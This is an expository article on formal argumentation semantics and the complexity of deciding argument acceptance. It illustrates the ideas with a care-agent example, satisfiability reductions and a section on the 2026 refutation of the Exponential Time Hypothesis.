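# Computational tractability and the choice of argumentation semantics

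## How argumentation semantics decide what an agent accepts

Formal argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that models reasoning as conflict between arguments. A program that reasons this way gathers the arguments relevant to a question, works out which of them conflict, and applies a fixed rule, called an argumentation semantics, to find which ones it may accept together. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin review eleven such rules in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, and different rules can give different answers about the same arguments.

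The underlying model comes from Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). It starts from the common idea that whoever has the last word wins a dispute. An argument stands if its holder can answer every objection to it. Dung showed that much earlier work fits this pattern, including logic programming, parts of cooperative game theory, and default logic, which draws conclusions that later information may overturn.

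Recent systems combine argumentation frameworks with large language models. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) describes a program that checks factual claims against retrieved evidence. Each item of evidence becomes an argument, and when two items contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. The program marks the items that survive under grounded semantics, and a language model receives those marks and gives the verdict. *ArgRE* (2026), a system for agents that negotiate requirements, uses grounded semantics as the conservative option and preferred semantics as the more liberal one.

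"Accept" is weaker than "believe". *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning: 25 years later*, a retrospective on Dung's paper, gives the example of a person who accepts a supreme court's decision without believing it. Accepting an argument in this sense means treating it as standing, given the arguments and attacks known so far.

### Arguments, attacks and defense

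An argumentation framework is a graph with a node for each argument and an arrow from each argument to any argument it attacks. It leaves out an argument's wording, its source and the strength of its evidence, so a designer who wants these to count must build them into the attacks, as Han and colleagues do with credibility. Baroni and colleagues describe a longer process in which a program builds the arguments and attacks from its knowledge base, applies a semantics to the resulting framework, and then draws the conclusions of the accepted arguments.

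Take an invented example. An agent that helps to run a patient's care has four arguments to weigh:

- a: give treatment A
- b: give treatment B
- c: withhold treatment
- d: tell the family that treatment is under way

The patient can have either treatment but not both, so a and b attack each other. The only reason to withhold treatment is that none is suitable, so a and b each attack c, and c attacks neither. If the agent withheld treatment, the message to the family would be false, so c attacks d. The full set of attacks is a ⇄ b, a → c, b → c, c → d.

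A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. Four arguments give sixteen possible sets, including the empty set ∅, and seven of these are conflict-free: ∅, {a}, {b}, {c}, {d}, {a, d} and {b, d}.

That condition is weak. The set {d} meets it even though c attacks d and nothing in the set attacks c, so {d} does not defend d. A set S defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of S attacks the attacker. The set {a} therefore defends d, because a attacks c, and it also defends a, because a attacks b. Dung's characteristic function F maps any set S to the set of all arguments that S defends. For the care agent, F({a}) = {a, d}. The empty set can defend only arguments that have no attackers, and every argument in this graph has at least one, so F(∅) = ∅.

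A conflict-free set S is admissible if it defends all its members (S ⊆ F(S)), and it is a complete extension if it contains exactly the arguments it defends (S = F(S)). An extension is a set of arguments that a semantics allows an agent to accept together. The set {a} is admissible but not complete, because it defends d against d's only attacker but does not contain d. The care agent has three complete extensions: ∅, {a, d} and {b, d}.

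*A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics* (Caminada, 2008) restates the definition with labels. An argument is "in" exactly when all its attackers are out, "out" exactly when at least one attacker is in, and "undecided" when neither condition holds. The extension {a, d} corresponds to labelling a and d in, and b and c out. The empty extension corresponds to labelling all four arguments undecided. An agent cannot label just any argument undecided, because an argument without attackers must be in and any argument it attacks must be out.

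Caminada interprets each complete labelling as a reasonable position someone could take. Complete semantics admits all these labellings. Grounded, preferred, stable, semi-stable and ideal semantics each select from them by different criteria, while naive semantics does not start from them.

### Grounded semantics

Grounded semantics selects the smallest complete extension, which is always unique and leaves the most arguments undecided. Baroni and colleagues describe this as accepting only what one cannot avoid accepting. For the care agent, the grounded extension is ∅, so the agent accepts no treatment, no withholding and no message.

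An agent can find the grounded extension by applying F to the empty set, then to each result, until nothing changes. The first round adds the arguments that have no attackers, and each later round adds the arguments that the accepted ones now defend. For the care agent, the procedure stops at once because F(∅) = ∅.

It gets further on a chain of three arguments in which x attacks y and y attacks z. Caminada has a story that fits. Ralph goes fishing because it is Sunday (z). He does not go, because it is Mother's Day and he visits his parents (y). He cannot visit them, because it is a leap year and they are away on vacation (x). The rounds run as follows:

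1. F(∅) = {x}, since x has no attacker.
2. F({x}) = {x, z}, since x attacks y, the only attacker of z.
3. F({x, z}) = {x, z}, so the procedure stops.

Ralph goes fishing. In labels, x is in, y is out and z is in, and Caminada says that x reinstates z.

No round removes an argument, because a larger set defends at least as much as a smaller one. Every round before the last therefore adds at least one, so in a framework with n arguments the set stops changing after at most n rounds, as Andrews and San Mauro (2025) point out in *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks*. They call the grounded extension a model of "maximally skeptical reasoning".

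The procedure also explains why the care agent accepts nothing. The defense of every argument in a grounded extension traces back to some argument that has no attackers, and self-defense does not count. Argument a is defended against b only by itself, so the iteration never reaches a set that contains a. Baroni and colleagues call sets whose arguments are all defended in this way strongly admissible, and the grounded extension is the largest of them.

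An undecided argument can still prevent another from being accepted. No complete extension contains c, but under grounded semantics c keeps d undecided, because the two arguments that could defeat c are themselves undecided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) uses the term "zombie" argument for something close to this, an argument that the reasoner is not committed to but that can still undermine the reasoner's commitment to another.

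### Preferred, stable and semi-stable semantics

Preferred semantics selects every admissible set that cannot be enlarged and remain admissible. Baroni and colleagues warn that terms such as "preferred" and "ideal" imply no value judgement. The care agent has two preferred extensions, {a, d} and {b, d}, one for each way of resolving the conflict between a and b. Grounded semantics accepts neither a nor b. Every framework has at least one preferred extension, since the empty set is always admissible and can be enlarged until no more arguments fit.

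A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, so no argument remains undecided. Both {a, d} and {b, d} qualify, because each attacks the other treatment and c.

Some frameworks, however, have no stable extension. In another of Caminada's examples, Bert says that Ernie is unreliable, Ernie says that Elmo is, and Elmo says that Bert is. If the agent accepts Bert's statement, it must answer the attack from Elmo's. Only Ernie's statement attacks Elmo's, and Bert's statement discredits Ernie. The same problem arises if the agent starts with Ernie's or Elmo's statement, so the only preferred extension is ∅ and there is no stable extension. Dung argued that the absence of a stable extension need not indicate a bug in the knowledge base, as many researchers had thought. He showed the same pattern in a matchmaking problem with a love triangle, in which three people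 each love the next. The description of that situation contains no error, but there is no stable way to marry any of the three.

Semi-stable semantics relaxes this demand by selecting the complete extensions that leave a minimal set of arguments undecided, where minimal again refers to set inclusion, not count. If stable extensions exist, the semi-stable extensions are the same sets, so the care agent's answers do not change. A finite framework has a semi-stable extension even when it has no stable one, and for Bert, Ernie and Elmo that extension is ∅.

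Every semi-stable extension is preferred, but a preferred extension need not be semi-stable. Baroni and colleagues give an example with five arguments, relabelled here. p and q attack each other, q attacks r, r attacks s, s attacks t, and t attacks r. If the agent accepts p, then q is rejected and r, s and t stay undecided. If it accepts q, then r is rejected, so s is accepted and t is rejected. The preferred extensions are {p} and {q, s}, and only {q, s} is stable or semi-stable. Preferred semantics therefore allows either p or q. Semi-stable semantics allows only q, because accepting q also decides r, s and t, which is an odd reason to choose it if the question was whether to accept p or q.

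### Ideal and naive semantics

Ideal semantics again gives a single answer, the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension. Baroni and colleagues explain it as a meeting with one delegate for each preferred extension. The delegates label an argument in or out only if they all agree, then withdraw labels until what remains can defend itself.

The care agent has two preferred extensions, {a, d} and {b, d}. They differ on a and b, so both become undecided. In both extensions, c is out and d is in. But c can be out only if one of its attackers is in, and both are now undecided, so c becomes undecided too. Since d can be in only if c is out, d also becomes undecided. The ideal extension is therefore ∅, the same as the grounded extension.

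The ideal extension contains everything in the grounded extension and sometimes more. Suppose two arguments attack each other and one of them also attacks itself. The self-attacking argument cannot belong to any conflict-free set, so the only preferred extension contains just the other argument, which is also in the ideal extension. The grounded extension is empty because the iteration that builds it starts from unattacked arguments, and both arguments are attacked.

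Naive semantics drops the idea of defense. It selects every conflict-free set that can't be enlarged without introducing a conflict, and ignores which of two conflicting arguments attacks the other. The care agent's naive extensions are {a, d}, {b, d} and {c}, where c stands alone because it conflicts with all three other arguments. Withholding treatment, which no complete extension includes, now ranks equally with the other positions. For Ralph's Sunday, the naive extensions are {x, z} and {y}, even though x attacks y and nothing attacks x. Baroni and colleagues call the semantics "rather poor" because it discards essential information in the graph.

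### Credulous and skeptical acceptance

When a semantics yields several extensions, the designer needs a second rule to determine which arguments an agent accepts. The credulous rule accepts any argument that belongs to at least one extension, while the skeptical rule accepts only those that belong to every extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia connects the credulous rule with practical choices, where a reasoner surveys the defensible options and then picks one by its preferences or values. The skeptical rule suits a reasoner who wants only uncontested conclusions, for instance to update a store of beliefs.

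For the care agent the two rules give these results:

| Semantics | Extensions | Credulously accepted | Skeptically accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | ∅, {a, d}, {b, d} | a, b, d | none |
| Grounded | ∅ | none | none |
| Ideal | ∅ | none | none |
| Preferred, stable, semi-stable | {a, d}, {b, d} | a, b, d | d |
| Naive | {a, d}, {b, d}, {c} | a, b, c, d | none |

Under preferred, stable and semi-stable semantics, the agent skeptically accepts only d. It has a settled argument for telling the family that treatment is under way, but none for either treatment. Baroni and colleagues call this "floating" acceptance because d is in both extensions but is defended by a different argument in each. Logicians have debated such conclusions for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites John Horty's view that a reasoner may draw them when conclusions are valuable and mistakes do little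 harm, and should avoid them as errors become more harmful.

The word "skeptical" has a second use. Dung calls grounded semantics skeptical and preferred semantics credulous, describing the semantics themselves. This differs from skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics. An agent that uses preferred semantics and the skeptical rule accepts d, while an agent that uses grounded semantics does not. The grounded extension lies inside every complete extension, so whatever a grounded agent accepts, a skeptical agent would also accept under preferred, semi-stable or ideal semantics, and under stable semantics wherever a stable extension exists.

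All of these disagreements require a cycle of attacks in the graph. Dung proved that a framework with no endless chain of attackers, which for a finite graph means no cycle, has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. Semi-stable and ideal semantics also select complete extensions, so they return the same set. Naive semantics is the exception, as Ralph's case shows. The theorem applies to the program that Han and colleagues describe. Each attacker in it is strictly more credible than its target, so attacks cannot form a cycle, and preferred semantics would have marked the same evidence as grounded semantics did. The designers' decision came earlier, in how they constructed the graph. The program records no attack between contradictory items of equal credibility, so it can accept both where a care agent would face a standoff.

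The care agent's graph does contain a cycle, and the choice of semantics there decides whether d stands. It also affects computing time. Grounded and naive extensions are quick to find, while most questions about preferred, stable and semi-stable extensions have no known method that is fast on every framework. A designer with a deadline therefore has a reason to prefer grounded or naive semantics that is unrelated to how cautious the agent should be or what it ought to tell the family, yet choosing for speed may also determine whether the agent accepts d.

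## What each semantics costs to compute

The complexity of a semantics is usually stated as how worst-case computing time grows with the number of arguments. The standard problem is to decide whether an agent accepts a given argument, credulously or skeptically. The agent could decide either by checking every set of arguments. The care agent has only sixteen sets to check, but an agent with 60 arguments has about 10¹⁸, so a usable method has to avoid most of that search.

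### The complexity classes

A problem is tractable, or in P, if a program can solve it in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³ for n arguments.

A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Finding the certificate may take far longer than checking it, as with a sudoku. For example, if the question is whether some stable extension contains a given argument, the certificate is an extension that contains it. A program can check the extension by testing that no member attacks another and that every argument outside has an attacker inside. A problem belongs to coNP if every "no" answer has such a certificate. If the question is whether every stable extension contains the argument, a single stable extension without it proves the answer is no.

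Σ2P and Π2P are classes at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A problem in Σ2P asks whether there is a choice that no reply can defeat. The choice alone is no longer a sufficient certificate, because checking that no reply defeats it is a coNP problem. A problem in Π2P asks whether every choice has a suitable reply. Dvořák, Gaggl and colleagues (2011), in *Making Use of Advances in Answer-Set Programming for Abstract Argumentation Systems*, define Σ2P as the problems that an NP procedure can solve with access to an NP solver, and Π2P as their complements.

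A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently, so a fast method for that problem would give a fast method for the whole class. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is complete for it. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though most researchers expect that they do. If they were equal, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy would also equal P, and every entry in the following table would be tractable.

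| Semantics | Credulous acceptance | Skeptical acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | in P (logarithmic space) | in P (logarithmic space) |
| Grounded | P-complete | P-complete |
| Complete | NP-complete | P-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π2P-complete |
| Semi-stable | Σ2P-complete | Π2P-complete |
| Ideal | coNP-hard, in Θ2P | coNP-hard, in Θ2P |

Θ2P, explained below in the discussion of ideal semantics, is a class between NP and the second level. Grounded and ideal semantics have one extension each, so their two columns agree. The entries follow Dvořák's doctoral thesis, *Computational Aspects of Abstract Argumentation* (2012), which collected the known results and filled several gaps. *Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models* (Gaggl, Linsbichler and colleagues, 2019) lists the same classes for grounded,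 complete, stable, preferred and semi-stable semantics.

### Naive and grounded semantics

Under naive semantics, an agent can decide about an argument by looking at its immediate neighbours, meaning the arguments it attacks and those that attack it. Dvořák gives both tests:

- An argument belongs to some naive extension exactly when it does not attack itself.
- An argument belongs to every naive extension exactly when it does not attack itself and all its neighbours do attack themselves.

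The credulous test works because an argument that does not attack itself forms a conflict-free set on its own, and any conflict-free set can be enlarged into a naive extension by adding arguments until no other fits. The skeptical test works for the same reason. A neighbour that does not attack itself also belongs to some naive extension, and that extension must leave out the original argument. Running these tests requires storing only a few positions in the graph at a time, which is what "logarithmic space" means in the table.

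The tests are fast because they use little of the graph. If no argument attacks itself, naive semantics credulously accepts every argument and skeptically accepts only those in no conflict. That is the right answer for some purposes, such as database repair. *Computing Repairs Under Functional and Inclusion Dependencies via Argumentation* (Mahmood, Virtema and colleagues, 2023) treats the rows of a database as arguments, and two rows attack each other when they break a rule such as "each employee has one department". A naive extension is a repair, meaning a maximal set of rows that obeys the rules. In the paper's example of four rows, two rows place one employee in both Marketing and Sales, two place another in both Production and Distribution, and a third conflict concerns a supervisor's building. There are three repairs. Every row belongs to at least one of them and no row belongs to all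 three, which agrees with the tests.

Grounded semantics takes more work, though still not much. It needs at most n rounds for n arguments, and each round only compares every argument's attackers with the set accepted so far. For 1,000 arguments, that is at most 1,000 passes over the graph.

A P-complete problem is among the hardest in P. Dvořák proves this hardness by translating a simple kind of rule-based reasoning into frameworks. Each rule becomes an argument that attacks the rule's conclusion, and each proposition attacks the rules that need it as a premise. Further self-attacks keep the intermediate propositions out of the extension. A last argument, t, has the goal proposition as its only attacker.

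Suppose the rules are "p holds", "if p then q", and "if p and q then z", and the goal is z. The first rule has no premises, so it has no attackers. Round one accepts it, and it attacks p. Round two accepts the second rule, whose only attacker was p. Round three accepts the third rule, because accepted rules now attack both its premises. Round four accepts t, which shows that z follows from the rules. The rounds follow the derivation step by step. Dvořák concludes that such problems are inherently sequential, so extra processors would help little. He also concludes that grounded semantics can express somewhat more than naive semantics.

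Under complete semantics, skeptical acceptance is easy to compute and credulous acceptance is hard. Skeptical acceptance is the same problem as acceptance under grounded semantics, because the grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. Credulous acceptance is the same problem as under preferred semantics, because any admissible set can be extended to a complete extension and then to a preferred one. Under both complete and preferred semantics, an argument is therefore credulously accepted exactly when some admissible set contains it.

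### Satisfiability as an argumentation problem

That search for an admissible set is NP-complete. It is in NP because a program can quickly check a proposed set, and a translation of logical formulas into frameworks shows that it is NP-hard.

A formula for the satisfiability problem is a list of clauses, and each clause joins some literals (variables or negated variables) with "or". The problem is to find out whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. With three literals per clause it is called 3-SAT, and it is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Dunne, in *The Computational Complexity of Ideal Semantics I*, presents a translation that Dimopoulos and Torres first gave in nearly the same form in 1996. It makes one argument for each literal, one for each clause and one, Φ, for the whole formula. The attacks are as follows:

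- x and ¬x attack each other, for every variable x
- each literal attacks the clauses it satisfies
- each clause attacks Φ

A clause argument can be read as the objection "this clause is false". A true literal in the clause refutes the objection, and Φ is accepted if every objection is refuted.

Take the formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y), and call its clauses C1 and C2. The framework has seven arguments, and the attacks are x ⇄ ¬x, y ⇄ ¬y, x → C1, y → C1, ¬x → C2, y → C2, C1 → Φ and C2 → Φ. The set {y, Φ} is admissible, since y attacks both clauses and also answers its own attacker, ¬y. Each of the four possible assignments gives one preferred extension:

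| Assignment | Preferred extension | Does it contain Φ? |
|---|---|---|
| x true, y true | {x, y, Φ} | yes |
| x false, y true | {¬x, y, Φ} | yes |
| x true, y false | {x, ¬y, C2} | no |
| x false, y false | {¬x, ¬y, C1} | no |

The two assignments that satisfy the formula are the two whose extensions contain Φ. The same correspondence holds for every formula. An admissible set that contains Φ must include, for each clause, a literal that attacks it, and it cannot include both x and ¬x, so its literals describe a satisfying assignment. Conversely, the literals of a satisfying assignment defend Φ. A fast method for credulous acceptance would therefore give a fast method for satisfiability. Formulas with two literals per clause, like this one, are easy to solve by other means. The hardness result relies on formulas with three literals per clause, which are translated in the same way.

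All four preferred extensions are also stable, so the translation proves NP-hardness for stable semantics too.

Grounded semantics accepts none of the seven arguments, because each has an attacker. A literal and its negation attack each other, the literals in a clause attack that clause, and the clauses attack Φ. Grounded semantics therefore leaves Φ undecided, although the formula is satisfiable. It would do the same for an unsatisfiable formula such as (x) ∧ (¬x), so the result doesn't show whether a satisfying assignment exists. A grounded agent is quick on this framework because it never searches for one.

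A high entry in the table can therefore be an advantage as well as a drawback. Dvořák notes that low complexity suits a designer who wants short running times, but for one who wants to express difficult problems, he calls sufficiently high complexity an essential ingredient of a reasonable semantics. For instance, if an agent has to fit treatments, staff and rooms together, the conflicts between its options may amount to a satisfiability problem. Preferred and stable semantics can represent the possible solutions as extensions, while grounded semantics may leave every option in the same graph undecided.

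Adding one argument, Ψ, turns the example into a coNP problem. Ψ stands for "the formula has not been satisfied", and its only attacker is Φ. Every stable extension then contains exactly one of Φ and Ψ, so Ψ belongs to all of them if and only if no assignment satisfies the formula. Skeptical acceptance under stable semantics is therefore as hard as proving that a formula is unsatisfiable.

The stable row also depends on a convention. When no stable extension exists, as with Bert, Ernie and Elmo, Gaggl and colleagues count every argument as skeptically accepted because no extension excludes it. An agent that applied this definition literally would accept all three statements, even though each attacks another. The designer can instead require that at least one extension exists. Dvořák reports that this version is complete for DP, a slightly larger class whose problems combine one NP question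 with one coNP question.

### Preferred and semi-stable semantics

Credulous acceptance under preferred semantics is in NP because every admissible set that contains the argument can be extended to a preferred extension, so there is no need to check maximality. For skeptical acceptance, a counterexample must be a preferred extension without the argument. An admissible set without the argument is not enough, since the empty set is always admissible. Verifying a counterexample therefore also requires checking that no admissible set strictly contains it, which is coNP-complete.

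An argument belongs to every preferred extension exactly when each admissible set is part of an admissible set that contains the argument. This condition has the "for every set there is a set" form of a Π2P problem, and Dunne and Bench-Capon proved in 2002 that checking it is as hard as any problem in that class.

Their proof, which Dunne sets out, starts from formulas with two groups of variables. The question is whether, whatever values the first group takes, the second can be given values that make the formula true. The proof adds three arguments, b1, b2 and b3, to the framework for satisfiability. b1 attacks b2, b2 attacks b3, and b3 attacks b1. Φ attacks all three, and b1 also attacks every literal of the second group.

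No admissible set can contain any of the three arguments in the circle. A circle of three cannot defend any of its members without outside help, as in the example of Bert, Ernie and Elmo, and Φ, the only outside argument that attacks this circle, attacks all three members. Φ is therefore the only usable defense against b1, so an admissible set can contain literals of the second group only if it also contains Φ. The agent has to complete the whole assignment successfully or leave the second group undecided.

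For example, if the opponent fixes x in the two-clause formula and y is left to be chosen, setting y to true satisfies both clauses whatever x is. The preferred extensions are now {x, y, Φ} and {¬x, y, Φ}, and both contain Φ. The two extensions with ¬y disappear because ¬y can no longer defend itself against b1. If the opponent fixes y instead and x is left to be chosen, the formula cannot be satisfied when y is false, because x would have to be both true and false. The set {¬y} then cannot be enlarged, so it is a preferred extension without Φ. Skeptical acceptance of Φ gives the correct answer to the two-layer question in both cases, whereas grounded semantics leaves everything undecided in both frameworks.

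For semi-stable semantics, even credulous acceptance is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. In the previous section's example with p, q, r, s and t, the set {p} is preferred but not semi-stable, because {q, s} decides more arguments. Finding an admissible set that contains p is therefore not enough to show that p is credulously accepted. The agent also has to compare that set with other admissible sets, including those that reject p. The problem is whether some admissible set contains the argument and no other admissible set decides strictly more arguments than that set does, which is the form of a Σ2P problem.

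Dunne and Caminada showed in 2008 that both tasks lie no higher than the second level, but their lower bounds were below that level. *Complexity of Semi-Stable and Stage Semantics in Argumentation Frameworks* (Dvořák and Woltran, 2010) raised the lower bounds to the second level with another extension of the satisfiability framework. The extension uses self-attacking arguments, which an agent can never accept but can reject or leave undecided. Semi-stable semantics minimizes what is left undecided, so it favors sets that attack these arguments.

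Each literal in the opponent's group attacks its own self-attacking marker. An extension with x rejects the marker of x and leaves the marker of ¬x undecided, while an extension with ¬x does the reverse. Neither extension's set of decided arguments strictly contains the other's, so neither rules out the other. Φ attacks another self-attacking argument, b, so among extensions that agree on the opponent's choices, one that contains Φ rules out one that does not. An extension without Φ can therefore remain only if no completion of the opponent's choices satisfies the formula.

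Φ then belongs to every semi-stable extension exactly when the two-layer formula is true, which makes skeptical acceptance Π2P-hard. The framework also has an argument representing the failure of Φ, and the two attack each other. This second argument belongs to some semi-stable extension exactly when the formula is false, so credulous acceptance is Σ2P-hard. Dvořák and Woltran show that neither result depends on self-attacks, since a cycle of three arguments can replace each self-attacking one.

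The level of a problem affects the programming as well as the running time. A designer can give an NP or coNP question to an existing satisfiability solver as a single formula, but a second-level question would generally require an enormous formula. Dvořák and colleagues found that programs for preferred and semi-stable semantics were complicated and "hardly accessible for non-experts" when written in the standard form of answer-set programming, a rule language for search problems. A newer front end that automatically selects maximal or minimal solutions made the programs much simpler.

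Listing all extensions is a separate task, and the list can be very long. A framework made of 30 pairs, with the two arguments in each pair attacking each other, has only 60 arguments but 2³⁰ preferred extensions, about a billion. Gaggl and colleagues report that for complete, preferred, stable and semi-stable semantics, no algorithm can list all extensions in time polynomial in the size of the framework and the number of extensions, assuming that P and NP differ.

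### Ideal semantics

The definition of ideal semantics refers to all preferred extensions, so one might expect it to cost at least as much as skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics. Dunne showed that it is easier, given the usual assumptions about the classes. An admissible set lies inside every preferred extension exactly when no admissible set contains any of its attackers. An agent can therefore find the ideal extension without examining skeptical acceptance at all:

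1. For each argument, ask an NP solver whether some admissible set contains it.
2. Keep the arguments for which the answer is yes, provided that the answer is no for all their neighbours.
3. Delete any argument that the remaining ones do not defend, and repeat until nothing changes.

For the care agent, the answer in step 1 is yes for a, b and d and no for c. Step 2 removes a and b because they are neighbours, and keeps d. Step 3 removes d because no remaining argument defends it against c. The result is the empty set, the same result that the meeting of delegates reached in the previous section.

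Only step 1 takes a lot of computation, and the agent can write down all its questions in advance, because none depends on the answer to another. Θ2P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with one such batch of NP questions. It contains both NP and coNP, and researchers believe it lies strictly below the second level.

The exact complexity of ideal acceptance is less certain than that of the other entries. Dunne proved that it is coNP-hard, and that it is complete for Θ2P if the translations between problems may use random choices and fail with a very small probability. When Dvořák surveyed the field in 2012, nobody had proved completeness with deterministic translations.

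### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Proving a problem NP-hard does not establish how slow the best algorithm must be. To get sharper estimates, researchers have often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ on formulas with n variables. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, which rules out polynomial-time algorithms for 3-SAT but allows running times between polynomial and exponential.

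The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation with a computer-checked proof. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the new running time as 2 raised to a constant times n·log log n/√(log n), up to a polynomial factor. That exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for any positive constant c it falls below cn once n is large enough. The method works for any fixed number of literals per clause, and it also refutes the strong version of the hypothesis, which concerned formulas with longer clauses. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains an independent refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

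Lower bounds that depend on the hypothesis have lost their support, although Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that they may still be true. The entries in the complexity table do not depend on it, because they rest on translations like those worked through above, which remain valid however fast 3-SAT can be solved. The new algorithm is still far from polynomial, and P versus NP remains open.

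The derivation of a more precise time bound for argumentation no longer works. It showed that, under the hypothesis, credulous acceptance under preferred or stable semantics takes time exponential in the number of arguments. It relied on the satisfiability translation, which turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into 2n + m + 1 arguments, and on a standard technique for keeping the number of clauses proportional to the number of variables.

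In some cases the conclusion no longer holds either. If the number of attackers per argument is bounded, the stable extensions are the solutions of a formula with one variable per argument and clauses of bounded length, so the new algorithm applies directly. If arguments can have many attackers, the clauses become long, and splitting them into short ones adds variables that can cancel the gain. Fortnow describes a similar obstacle for the traveling salesman problem, whose translation into 3-SAT needs too many variables for the new algorithm to help.

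None of this makes an agent faster today. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate when the algorithm begins to do better than trying every assignment. For inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, the algorithm is an exhaustive search, and no computer could store a framework large enough to benefit.

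## When the cost ranking changes

The complexity table describes the worst case over all finite frameworks whose arguments and attacks the agent already knows. On many simpler graphs, preferred and stable semantics take little more time to compute than grounded semantics, so speed is not a reason to choose one over another. Other applications add preferences, probabilities or hidden arguments to the plain framework, and grounded semantics can then be as hard to compute as the alternatives, or harder.

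### Graphs without cycles

Dung proved that a finite framework without cycles has only one complete extension. The agent can list the arguments of a finite framework so that every attacker comes before its targets exactly when there are no cycles. The first argument in the list has no attackers, so it must be in. When the agent reaches a later argument, all its attackers already have labels. If one of them is in, the argument is out, and otherwise it is in. The agent never has a choice and never leaves an argument undecided, so one pass over the graph finds the only complete labelling, which is also stable.

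Suppose a hospital policy puts treatment A ahead of treatment B, so that b no longer attacks a. The care agent's remaining attacks are a → b, a → c, b → c and c → d. Now a is in, b and c are out, and d is in. Grounded semantics, which accepted nothing before, returns {a, d}, and so do preferred, stable, semi-stable and ideal semantics. Naive semantics still has its original three extensions.

Very short cycles are enough to make the problem hard again. Credulous acceptance under preferred and stable semantics is NP-hard in the satisfiability framework from the previous section, even though its only cycles are the pairs x ⇄ ¬x.

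### Symmetric, bipartite and tree-like graphs

Some graphs with cycles are also easier to evaluate. *Complexity in finitary argumentation (extended version)* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) lists symmetric and bipartite graphs, along with acyclic ones, as classes that allow more efficient evaluation.

In a symmetric graph every attack goes both ways, as in the database repairs of the previous section. Any conflict-free set then defends itself, because its members attack all their attackers. The preferred extensions are therefore the naive extensions, and the quick tests on an argument's neighbours apply to both. If no argument attacks itself, preferred semantics skeptically accepts the same arguments as grounded semantics, namely those with no conflicts. Preferred and grounded semantics then differ only for an agent that uses the credulous rule.

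In a bipartite graph, arguments fall into two sides and attacks run only between them, as in a debate between two parties who never contradict themselves. Only arguments on the same side can defend each other. To find the credulously accepted arguments on one side, the agent starts with the whole side, deletes every argument that has an attacker none of the remaining arguments attack, and repeats until nothing changes. Skeptical acceptance is also easy to compute. A bipartite graph has no odd-length cycles, so all its preferred extensions are stable, and an argument belongs to every one of them exactly when none of its attackers is credulously accepted.

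Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. If it is small, an algorithm can cut the graph at a few arguments, solve the pieces and combine the answers. For any fixed treewidth, the running time grows linearly with the number of arguments, but it rises steeply with the treewidth. The earlier framework of 30 mutually attacking pairs has treewidth 1, so deciding whether an agent accepts any one of its arguments is trivial, even though the framework has about a billion preferred extensions.

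### Value-based frameworks

A designer can also remove cycles on purpose. In the value-based frameworks of Trevor Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law, each argument promotes a value, and an audience is a ranking of the values. An attack succeeds unless the target's value ranks above the attacker's. The agent deletes the failed attacks and evaluates the remaining framework.

Every cycle that involves at least two values loses an attack in this way. Because the cycle ends where it began, a fall in value rank at one step requires a rise at another. At the rise, an argument attacks one with a higher-ranked value, and the attack fails. If no cycle consists only of arguments with the same value, as is usually assumed, every ranking leaves an acyclic graph with one extension.

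For the care agent, let a promote length of life, b and c promote comfort (an unsuitable treatment would only cause distress), and d promote openness.

- If life ranks above comfort, b's attack on a fails. Then a is in, b and c are out, and d is in.
- If comfort ranks above life, a's attacks on b and c fail. Then b is in, a and c are out, and d is in.

The rank of openness makes no difference, since c is out in both cases. The two results, {a, d} and {b, d}, are the agent's preferred extensions from the first section. The ranking determines which treatment the agent accepts, and whoever chose it can explain the choice in terms of life and comfort.

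A drawback of deleting attacks is that an agent can end up accepting options that conflict. If c promoted a separate value, caution, and an audience ranked caution first, both attacks on c would fail. If the audience also ranked life above comfort, the agent would accept both "give treatment A" and "withhold treatment", because no attack between them would remain in the graph.

The computational difficulty returns when the audience is not fixed. An argument is subjectively accepted if it is accepted under at least one ranking of the values, and objectively accepted if it is accepted under every ranking. The number of rankings grows from 120 for five values to 3,628,800 for ten. Subjective acceptance is in NP because a ranking is a certificate that the agent can check in one pass.

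The satisfiability framework shows that subjective acceptance is also NP-hard. Each literal gets its own value, and the clauses and Φ share one further value. Ranking the value of x above that of ¬x puts x in and ¬x out, so every ranking corresponds to an assignment. If the clauses' value ranks lowest, all the literals' attacks on clauses succeed, and Φ is in exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. Raising that value can only protect clauses from attack, which never helps Φ. Φ is therefore in under some ranking exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Adding an argument Ψ that has the same value as Φ and is attacked only by Φ shows that objective acceptance is coNP-hard, because Ψ is in under every ranking exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. Subjective acceptance is NP-complete, and objective acceptance is coNP-complete.

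### Credibility scores in Qlt-Arg

Qlt-Arg, a fact-checking program built by Han and colleagues, uses credibility scores much as a value-based framework uses a ranking. Its graphs have no cycles, so the scores determine which evidence it accepts under any admissibility-based semantics.

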